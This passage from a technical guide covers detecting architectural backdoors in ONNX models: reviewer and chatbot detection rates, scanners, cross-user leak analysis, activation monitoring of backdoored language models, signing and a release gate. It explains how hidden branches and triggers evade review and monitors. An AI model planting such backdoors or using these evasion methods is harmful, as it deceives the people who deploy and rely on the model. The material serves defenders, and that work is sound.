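| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| All six | 30 | 11 |

This is the source of an often-quoted figure of 37% (11 out of 30). The published total is 10, but the rows add up to 11, and only 11 gives 37%. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* misreports the figure as the share of "professional reviewers" who noticed a backdoor. The participants were students and researchers, and the figure is a share of viewings, not people, because each participant looked at five models on average. Langford and colleagues also write that participants found backdoors in 10 of 55 cases, but 25 of those 55 cases were clean models.

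Participants had low confidence in about half of their correct identifications. They also suspected a harmless part in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean models. A company that relied on reviewers like these would miss most backdoors and spend much of its time investigating ordinary code.

An ONNX graph would make some of these backdoors easier to find. The one in SwinTransformer used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an "x", so two different variables appeared to be the same. The code editor displayed a warning about the letters, but only one viewing in six led to a correct identification. In an exported graph, the two variables are separate values with separate connections, so the similar letters no longer hide the difference.

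Other parts could look more suspicious in a graph. The harmless code that participants suspected most often included a step that rescales an image. It separates the three color channels, multiplies and adds fixed numbers, and joins the channels again. As ONNX nodes, this would look similar to the start of the red-square branch. The two studies are good evidence that quick code review is unreliable, but they don't provide a detection rate for people reading graphs.

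**Language models as reviewers.** In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the same six backdoored models to two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. Their three prompts ranged from a general question about anything suspicious to a full explanation with an example of a backdoor. Bard identified three of the six backdoors with two of the prompts and two with the other. GPT-3.5 identified one backdoor with one prompt and none with the other two.

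Bard answered 8 of 18 correctly, slightly better than the participants' 11 of 30, but both samples are tiny. The general question also produced many false suspicions. For two clean models, GPT-3.5 listed six and nine suspicious parts, and Bard listed five and four.

Both chatbots are now far out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could do. A team that wants to use a current model should test it on the team's own ONNX files, some clean and some with harmless planted branches, and count both the planted branches it finds and its false alarms.

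### Reading the graph in Netron

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, a guide to the warnings from the company's model scanner, suggests opening a suspicious model in Netron. This is good advice for the person detector, because someone who knows what a simple image classifier normally looks like could probably spot the extra paths without a clean copy.

The advice is much less useful for a large model. Küchler and colleagues added two of their backdoors to Gemma-2B, a small language model whose graph has more than 4,000 operators. The backdoors added only 19 operators and about 8 KB to the 5.7 GB file. At ten seconds per operator, reading the whole graph would take over 11 hours, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the 19 that were added. Küchler and colleagues consider this kind of manual audit practically infeasible.

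Harmless models can also look suspicious. Langford and colleagues recommend checking the graph after all optimizations, but they point out that part of YOLOv5 looks much like a backdoor. They also warn that torchviz, another viewer, shows only components with parameters and so omits most architectural backdoors.

A reviewer can save time by first checking the places where a detector is most likely to be. Langford and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know a model's weights can build a detector only on data whose meaning is clear without them. In most networks, that means the raw input, the final output and any layers whose weights stay frozen. A script can list every node in an ONNX file that reads the input or lies between the last trained layer and the output, and the list is usually short.

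Checking the output end of the graph matters as much as checking the input. The GoogLeNet backdoor, which reviewers found in only one viewing in eight, works on the model's scores rather than the image, and activates when the first three classes all seem to be present. A reviewer who looked only for extra paths from the image would miss it.

This shortcut is weaker when the attacker edits a finished ONNX file, because the file contains the trained weights. The attacker can run the model on the trigger, record the values in an internal layer and build a detector for them. Küchler and colleagues did this for a language model, using a detector that reads values from the first attention layer.

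Langford and colleagues also suggest banning long runs of operations that have no trained weights, since precise detectors usually need several such operations in a row. A script can easily find these runs, but ordinary models have them too. Older exports often write layer normalization, a standard part of language models, as about seven basic operations, most without weights, and repeat it in every layer. A team would have to recognize and exclude these common patterns before reading the rest. An attacker could then try to imitate one, but a reviewer would still have reason to question a copy of layer normalization in an odd place.

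### Commercial scanners

Several security companies sell scanners that search models for architectural backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' warning for ONNX files has the code PAIT-ONNX-200. The company's guide describes a backdoor as typically a "parallel path" from the model's input to its output, which normal inputs don't activate. According to the guide, a warning means that the model contains a backdoor, but the scan results use the more cautious label "Suspicious".

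The cautious label is more accurate because many image models have parallel paths that carry data around a few layers, and a tool that examines only a graph's shape can't determine why someone added one. The GoogLeNet backdoor also shows that a hidden branch doesn't need a path from the input.

JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* describes a broader category that covers hidden layers that activate under certain conditions, structures that bypass important calculations, and conditional paths that respond to particular inputs. JFrog lists the threat as arising when someone uses the model, not when a program loads it. Ring and Divyanshu show HiddenLayer's ModelScanner detecting the branch in their own person detector.

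None of these descriptions explains how the scanner decides that a path is malicious or gives an error rate. When JFrog announced its work with Hugging Face, it promised that its threat website would explain how it eliminates false positives, but the site's entry for ONNX backdoors doesn't. HiddenLayer's evidence is one detection of a branch that its own researchers designed. A scanner that flagged every model would also have passed that test, so buyers need to know how often the scanner flags clean models.

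Protect AI's scanner reported an architectural backdoor in the ONNX version of potion-base-8M, a small text model from Minish Lab. When a user, hugging-joe, asked about this on Hugging Face in *security warning on model.onnx*, Minish Lab replied that it believed the warning was a false positive and linked to its export code. It suggested that the model's unusual structure had triggered the warning. Models of this type look up a fixed set of numbers for each piece of text instead of passing the text through many layers.

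That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the publisher, and an attacker would also dispute the warning. The export code is more useful because anyone can read it, run it and compare the result with the published file using an ordinary graph diff. Asking for this code is probably the best first response to any scanner warning.

Other warnings are harder to assess. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* marks a model in NVIDIA's own repository as suspicious after a July 27, 2026 scan, but does not list the nodes that caused the result. Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* gives the same warning for a model that plays a simple training game. That game, Pyramids, comes from Unity's ML-Agents toolkit, as does SoccerTwos, the subject of the earlier Protect AI warning. The two models may well share some harmless structure that the toolkit's exporter produces. Scanning a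 freshly exported model would be an easy way to check.

Protect AI has extended the idea to TensorFlow models with a module, announced in *4M Models Scanned*, that looks for architectural backdoors. Scanners for poisoned models, such as the one in Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), address a different problem, because poisoning hides the backdoor in a language model's weights and adds no nodes.

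Before buying a scanner, a team can test it on a few dozen clean models of the kinds the team uses and on copies with planted branches. Some of those branches should avoid the Where and If operators. A useful scanner should also identify the nodes behind each warning, so that a reviewer can examine them instead of the whole graph.

### Tracing data between users

Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, which tests whether one user's request can affect another user's answer when a server processes them together. The tool traces where data could go in an ONNX graph (information-flow analysis), so it can look for backdoors that allow this interference without finding the trigger or recognizing suspicious nodes.

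The tool gives each request in the batch a number as its label. For every value in the model, it records which requests could have influenced that value. Keeping a full list would take too much memory, so it stores only the smallest and largest labels. When an operation combines two values with labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets

$$(a,b)\star(c,d)=\big(\min(a,c),\;\max(b,d)\big)$$

For a batch of two requests, the possibilities are:

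| Value | Smallest label | Largest label | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained weight | +∞ | −∞ | No request |
| Part of the first request | 1 | 1 | The first request |
| The same part multiplied by a weight | 1 | 1 | The first request |
| Part of the second request | 2 | 2 | The second request |
| A sum of parts from both | 1 | 2 | Both requests |

The smallest and largest labels are enough because the tool doesn't need to know exactly which requests mixed. If the two labels differ, at least two requests mixed. Later operations can't make the labels equal again, because they can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum.

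The tool has a rule for each operator it supports. Relu keeps the label of its input, while a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers used to compute each result. Operators that move data, such as Gather and ScatterND, need more complicated rules. The tool also marks random values, because a random number that selects a position in a tensor could select any position.

Finally, the tool compares each output's labels with the expected ones. The first user's answer should have the label (1, 1), but in Küchler and colleagues' data-stealing backdoor, a ScatterND node can write the second user's answer into the first user's place. The tool finds this possible route whether or not the trigger is present, so it doesn't need a test that activates the branch.

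The method can raise false alarms. Suppose a model subtracts a number in the second request from itself and adds the result, which is always zero, to the first user's answer. The second user has no influence on that answer, but it still carries the second user's label. The method accepts such false alarms so that it can prove there are no leaks, because a tool that dropped labels whenever an influence seemed unlikely could miss a real leak.

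Küchler and colleagues proved 361 of 1,680 public ONNX files safe and found unintended leaks through DynamicQuantizeLinear in 269. The other 1,050 files, or 62.5%, received neither verdict. To analyze a file, their tool had to validate it, fix all its tensor sizes, identify the dimension that separated the requests and have a rule for every operator. It can't handle models whose tensor sizes depend on the data.

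Of the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked. This is not a good estimate for ONNX models in general, because the researchers deliberately selected files in two compressed formats, and the operator responsible for the leak belongs to one type of compression. The leak is apparently common for teams that use that type.

Each proof covers only the input sizes the tool analyzed. A backdoor could respond to one specific size, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every version that will run in production. The engineers who deploy a model know its input sizes and batching, which should make the analysis easier than it was for 1,680 unfamiliar files. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to analyze on a server with 32 virtual processors, and each version needs to be analyzed only once.

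The tool's biggest limitation is that it looks only for data moving between users. The person detector would pass this check because its branch changes the answer only for the image it reads. A credit-scoring model with a branch that raises an applicant's own score would also pass.

The same technique might also help with some of those models. If a credit application includes a reference number that should have no effect on the score, a similar tool could give that number its own label and check whether the label reaches the output. This would reveal a branch triggered by the reference number. The technique wouldn't help with the person detector, because every pixel is supposed to influence the answer.

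### Monitoring the model's internal values

Briglia and colleagues took another approach and tried to detect a backdoor at the moment it activates. Their backdoors push a model's internal values in a chosen direction at one layer. Neighboring layers normally produce fairly similar values, so a sudden push should stand out. They measure the similarity between the values h at one layer and the next with the cosine of the angle between them:

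$$\cos(h_i,h_{i+1})=\frac{h_i\cdot h_{i+1}}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_{i+1}\rVert}$$

A result of 1 means that the two sets of values point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the received model on ordinary inputs for its task and calculate the similarities between its layers.
2. Train an isolation forest on the results. This is a standard method for finding outliers, which separates data with random splits and treats points that come apart quickly as unusual.
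3. Use further ordinary inputs to set a threshold for how unusual a result may be.
4. While the model is in use, raise an alert for any input that crosses the threshold.

The team needs ordinary inputs but no clean copy of the model, so the method works when it has only one file. Briglia and colleagues tested it on two of their backdoored models:

| | BLIP, image search | Qwen3-VL, questions about images |
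|---|---|---|
| Similarities measured per input | 12 | 108 |
| Triggered inputs detected | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| False alarms on clean inputs | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Alerts traced to the trigger | 94.0% | 99.8% |

The false alarms would be a problem in practice. If 10 of 10,000 image searches contained the trigger, the BLIP detector would catch about nine of them and raise about 990 false alarms. At the Qwen3-VL rates, the detector would catch all ten and raise about 260 false alarms.

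Tracing each alert to a word makes these numbers easier to manage. The system looks for the word or part of a word that contributed most to the alert, removes it, and tests the input again. For Qwen3-VL, this cleared the alert in 98.2% of cases. False alarms would probably trace back to many different words, while repeated attacks would trace back to the same one, so an analyst could start with the words that recur.

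The Qwen3-VL result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The trigger was the word "image", and the test compared questions containing that word with questions that didn't. Part of the difference could come from the word itself rather than from a hidden branch. Running a clean model on the same questions would show how large that part is.

This detector can't clear a model before release, because there is nothing unusual to detect until someone uses the trigger. It is useful mainly for monitoring, where it lets the service hold back a suspicious answer and collect evidence about the trigger. A team using ONNX would also have to make the runtime return the values between layers, which ONNX files normally don't list as outputs.

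The method's success also depends on how the backdoor works. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread the push over several layers or design it to keep neighboring layers similar. The method would probably miss the red-square branch even without such measures, because the branch replaces the person detector's scores after the last layer and leaves all the earlier values unchanged.

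### Disrupting a trigger without finding it

A team that can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Langford and colleagues propose a "weight sandbox", which adds a small layer before the model and another after it, both trained on the team's own data. The first layer slightly changes every input, so a trigger no longer reaches the hidden branch's detector in the form the attacker planned. The branch is still in the model, but the attacker doesn't know what would activate it.

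Langford and colleagues report that the sandbox disrupted their backdoors while preserving accuracy, but elsewhere they describe a minor loss of performance and only partial protection. The added layers are also awkward to train with an ONNX file, because most runtimes only make predictions and don't support training.

A fixed change to the input may be enough to disable a branch with a very exact trigger. If a program multiplies every pixel by 0.99 before passing the image to the person detector, the largest possible red value becomes 0.99. The branch accepts only values within about 0.00001 of 1, so no ordinary image can activate it. Such a small change in brightness should have little effect on the normal predictions. However, this method doesn't stop branches with a wider tolerance or triggers that don't depend on exact pixel values, such as the combination of classes that activates the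 GoogLeNet backdoor.

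## Signing, provenance and the order of checks before release

If somebody edits or replaces an ONNX file after approval, the team may deploy a file it never reviewed. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. Provenance, a record of how a file was produced and from which inputs, helps with changes made at earlier stages.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a program computes a cryptographic hash of it and combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can hash their own copy and check it against the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed that file and nobody has changed it since.

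A signature check doesn't show whether the graph was sound when it was signed. If a colleague adds a hidden branch to a credit-scoring model before the bank signs the export, the signature will be valid even though the export contains the branch.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a claim by a named party. The simplest claim is that a model has a certain hash. A producer can also sign claims about how they made the model or about its properties, such as a test score. Customers decide whose claims to believe, and can stop trusting a producer who signs a false one.

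Signing protects against a malicious distributor altering a model only if customers check the signature and know whose signature to expect. CoSAI goes too far in writing that signing "completely eliminated" this risk. An attacker can sign a tampered file with their own key, and that signature will be valid. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the guide to a signing tool, notes that verification has no sensible defaults, so the user must supply the expected key or identity.

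### Signing the graph, weights and configuration together

A deployed credit model might consist of three files:

| File | Contents | What someone could change if it were unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| `model.onnx` | Graph | Add a hidden branch |
| `model.onnx.data` | External weights | Substitute another model's weights |
| `config.json` | Input scaling and output labels | Swap "approve" and "decline" |

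Signing only `model.onnx` leaves the other two files unprotected, even if the graph contains the optional checksum for its external weights. *ONNX external_data checksum gap*, a user's test report on Hugging Face, found that neither `check_model` in ONNX 1.21.0 nor ONNX Runtime 1.23.2 compared that checksum with the weights.

Signing the three files separately is not much better, because someone could combine the graph from version 1 with the weights from version 2 and each signature would still be valid.

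*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this problem. The signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change. To verify the model, the tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

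The signer and the verifier can tell the tool to ignore some paths. IBM's *Signature verification* ignores the `.git` folder, which is harmless because a runtime doesn't use it. But a careless exclusion could leave the weights out of the manifest, so a team should check that it includes every external file the graph refers to.

Red Hat's guide confirms that the tool hashes files or pieces of files without interpreting the graph, so even re-saving an unchanged graph can invalidate the signature. Converting or optimizing a model also requires a new signature, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that repeated hashing on a CPU is impractical for the largest models. At 2 GB per second, hashing a 1 TB model takes a little over eight minutes, though most ONNX files probably take seconds.

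A company can sign models with a long-lived private key, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models in the company's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, instead issues a short-lived certificate after the signer logs in with an account such as Google or GitHub. It also records each signing in a public, append-only log, which the company can monitor for unauthorized signatures in its name.

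### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025. The paper's worked example verifies an ONNX file containing a detector for dashboard cameras. Another NVIDIA document calls complete coverage of the catalog an "eventual goal", possibly because that document is older or because the goal includes other publishers' models.

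According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's ready-made model containers automatically verify only checksums, so customers have to check the signature themselves. Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the model, the signature and the public certificate from the same NGC service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. A team should save the certificate when first using it, confirm it through another channel if possible, and investigate any later change.

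Other organizations have adopted signing more tentatively. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat offers its signing tool as a technology preview. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model and data-science site, that signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload. The signature would show which account uploaded a file, but someone using a stolen account would also get a valid signature.

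*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits, which identify the person who submitted a change, in only 132 (0.21%) of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face. A 2025 comparison of model hubs by Digregorio and colleagues lists Hugging Face's documented protections as scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and leaked passwords. A file that passes these scans is labelled "Safe", but the label doesn't identify the publisher.

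The ONNX project signs its Python package with Sigstore and publishes a build attestation, a signed statement about how it built the release. Someone who installs `onnx` can use these to detect a tampered copy, but they don't cover the `.onnx` models that people create with it. Checking the package still helps because a tampered copy could alter models during export. PyTorch's exporter also depends on `onnxscript` and on PyTorch itself, which need their own checks.

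### Build attestations and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a set of industry guidelines for proving where software came from. Version 1.2 has one track for source code and another for builds. An ONNX export fits the second track if one treats the export run as the build. Its provenance would then record the version of the model code, the checkpoint's hash and the platform that ran the export. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

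| Level | Requirement | Use for an ONNX export |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Reveals that someone exported the wrong checkpoint, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Reveals edits to the file after export |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps signing keys away from build steps | Also stops another job on the platform from altering the export |

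Level 3 protects against tampering during the build, but not against a tampered exporter that the team installs as an ordinary package. The platform would run that exporter and sign accurate provenance for a file with a hidden branch. SLSA's levels don't cover a build's dependencies, and the provenance lists them only on a best-effort basis, so it may omit the exporter's version.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. Some proposals extend this to AI models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes recording a model's hash, file format, custom code, scan results, tests and required permissions in CycloneDX, an existing format for such lists. Separate signed claims would cover training, including the dataset versions, code and software libraries.

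Bills of materials would be most useful after an incident. If a version of an exporter turned out to be malicious, a company could search its records for every model it exported with that version. Bills of materials would do little to reveal a hidden branch before an incident, because a few extra Equal and Where nodes add no new component. A team could improve on this by adding the operator list and the normalized graph hash to each bill.

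Adoption seems to lag behind the proposals. An abstract published by OpenSSF (2026) for an October 2026 conference talk still describes AI models as not covered by SLSA or bills of materials, and lists unsigned models among the gaps.

### The three ShadowLogic proposals

Schulz and colleagues, who hid a trigger phrase in two language models, recommend hashing or signing the full ONNX graph, keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases, and running automated graph diffs whenever a company redeploys a model. They also call traditional model checksums ineffective against their attack. That is true of checksums that cover only the weights, but adding a single node would change a hash of the whole `.onnx` file.

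How well each proposal works depends on where the branch enters:

| Where the branch enters | Signed graph | Public registry | Diff at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | No | No, if the publisher registers an export with the branch | Only if the baseline lacks the branch |
| Tampered exporter | No | Only if the registered graph came from a clean exporter | Only if the baseline came from a clean exporter |
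| Edit before signing | No | Only if someone registered the graph before the edit | Only if the baseline predates the edit |
| Edit after signing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler that runs after these checks | No | No | No |

All three detect edits to a finished, signed file, such as the one Schulz and colleagues made in their attack scenario, but they don't detect the branch if a compiler adds it later.

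The ONNX Model Hub has a public list with a hash for each model, but the list was in the same repository as the models, a weakness noted in GitHub's advisory on `onnx.hub`. A useful registry of model hashes would need different administrators and login credentials from the download site.

A registry would also have to handle many legitimate exports of a popular model, since each opset version, number format and optimization level can produce a different graph. A missing hash would often mean only that nobody had registered that export. A match would be more informative, but its value would depend on the registry's rules. If the maintainers accept whatever hash the publisher supplies, they will also register exports affected by a branch in the publisher's code.

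Schulz and colleagues want any change in operator order to invalidate the signature. This works for a file that should stay untouched, but in a registry or diff it would cause needless alarms whenever independent nodes were reordered.

### Reproducible export

Most of the conditional entries in the table require a clean baseline, and exporting the model twice is one way to get closer to one. SLSA calls a build "reproducible" if the same inputs give bit-for-bit identical output, and "verified reproducible" if at least two independent platforms have confirmed this.

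For a PyTorch model, the team first pins the versions of Python, PyTorch, `onnx`, `onnxscript` and their dependencies, with a hash for each package. It also fixes and records the export settings, including the opset version, example inputs, permitted shapes, optimization setting and any custom translation table. If the script doesn't specify an opset version, PyTorch chooses a recommended one, which may change after an upgrade.

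Next, the team runs the export in a new, isolated environment with no network access. The code and checkpoint should be read-only, and the signing key should be stored outside this environment. Isolation stops third-party model code from downloading more code during the export or affecting the next job.

A colleague then repeats the export on a second machine managed by a different administrator. If the first machine has a modified copy of the exporter, the two graphs will probably differ. But if both machines install the same malicious release, both graphs will contain the same hidden branch and the diff won't reveal it. SLSA warns similarly about rebuilders that share software. Using a different exporter version for the second export makes the two exports more independent but lengthens the diff.

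Some variation can remain even with pinned versions:

| Source of variation | Possible effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different folders | Other file paths in the source-line metadata | Use the same path on both machines |
| Different builds of the protobuf library | Same contents, different bytes | Pin the build and compare graph hashes |
| Different processors | Tiny differences in constants that the exporter precomputes | Use the same processor type, or allow a small tolerance for those constants |
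| Weights missing from the checkpoint | Random starting values in some layers | Stop the export if any weight is missing |

Matching exports are good evidence against tampering on one machine, but not against a branch in the source code.

### A worked release gate

Tan and colleagues propose checking every model at a "promotion gate", which allows it, blocks it or quarantines it until someone supplies missing evidence. Their paper is a position statement with no test results yet, but the three outcomes are also useful for an ONNX release.

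Suppose a company wants to use a person detector from an outside publisher, who provides a checkpoint and Python code but no ONNX file. The code contains the red-square branch from Ring and Divyanshu's experiment. The company's gate has eight steps:

| Step | Input | Stop the release if | Who may approve an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source review | Fixed version of the code; checkpoint and its signature, if any | Nobody can explain a line that affects the output, or a signature fails | Security lead for unexplained code; nobody for a failed signature |
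| 2. Isolated export | Approved code, checkpoint and pinned packages | The job tries to use the network, or the two exports differ without explanation | Build engineer who didn't write the export script |
| 3. Validation | Exported graph and external data | `check_model` fails, or a tensor stores its numbers in two places | Format specialist for a confirmed checker bug; nobody for an ambiguous tensor |
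| 4. Allowlist | Every operator, including those in subgraphs and functions | An operator or its library is not on the list | Security reviewer, for a named operator in this model only |
| 5. Graph diff | New graph and independent baseline | A node, connection or constant has no explanation | Two reviewers who did not write the code |
| 6. Output comparison | Original and exported models, with test data | Differences exceed limits set beforehand | Model owner, after measuring the effect on accuracy |
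| 7. Signing | Complete model folder and results of steps 1 to 6 | A result is missing, or a file has changed since the checks | Nobody |
| 8. Check at load | Files on the server, expected signer and approved version | The signature, signer, file list or version is wrong | Nobody |

The reviewer in step 1 reads the four-pixel check as part of the image preprocessing and approves it. Both exports in step 2 contain the branch, so they match, and validation also succeeds.

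Step 4 stops at the nodes that select and compare pixels because their operators are not on this model's allowlist. The developer who ran the export says again that the nodes are for preprocessing and asks for an exception. A careful security reviewer would trace the nodes to the output and refuse, but suppose this one is in a hurry and agrees.

For step 5, a colleague who hasn't seen the publisher's code has rebuilt the network from its description, loaded the same weights and exported it as the baseline. Compared with this baseline, the graph under review has extra paths from the image and a Where node after the last layer. Neither reviewer can explain why preprocessing would change the final scores, so the release stops.

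Step 6 would not have protected the company, because it compares the publisher's PyTorch model with the export. Both contain the branch, so their outputs would agree even on an image with the red square. The step is meant to catch export errors, such as a lost Relu node or a faulty fusion. The team should run it in the same setup as production.

After removing the branch from the code, the team starts again at step 1, because the earlier results are for a different file. Likewise, if the team runs an optimizer after export, it has to repeat steps 3 to 6 on the optimized file, with a separate allowlist and a baseline that has gone through the same optimizer.

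Each exception should name the approver, the reason and the exact file hash, and nobody should approve an exception they requested. Because the exception is tied to a hash, a Where node approved this month isn't automatically approved in the next release. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often reviewers make exceptions, and a company should do the same. If nearly every release needs an exception, the allowlist or tolerance is probably wrong.

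In step 7, a separate job hashes the files again, compares the hashes with those of the files the team checked, and signs the whole folder. The folder should contain the graph, external weights, labels, preprocessing settings, runtime settings and any custom operator libraries. It can also hold the results of the earlier steps. OMS has a section planned for such information, but an ordinary file in the folder already gets the same protection.

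CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature right after download and again just before loading. The server should keep the model's folder read-only between the second check and loading so that nobody can swap a file. It also needs to check that the version is the one currently approved, because an older release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and an attacker who can't forge a signature may be able to put the old files back.
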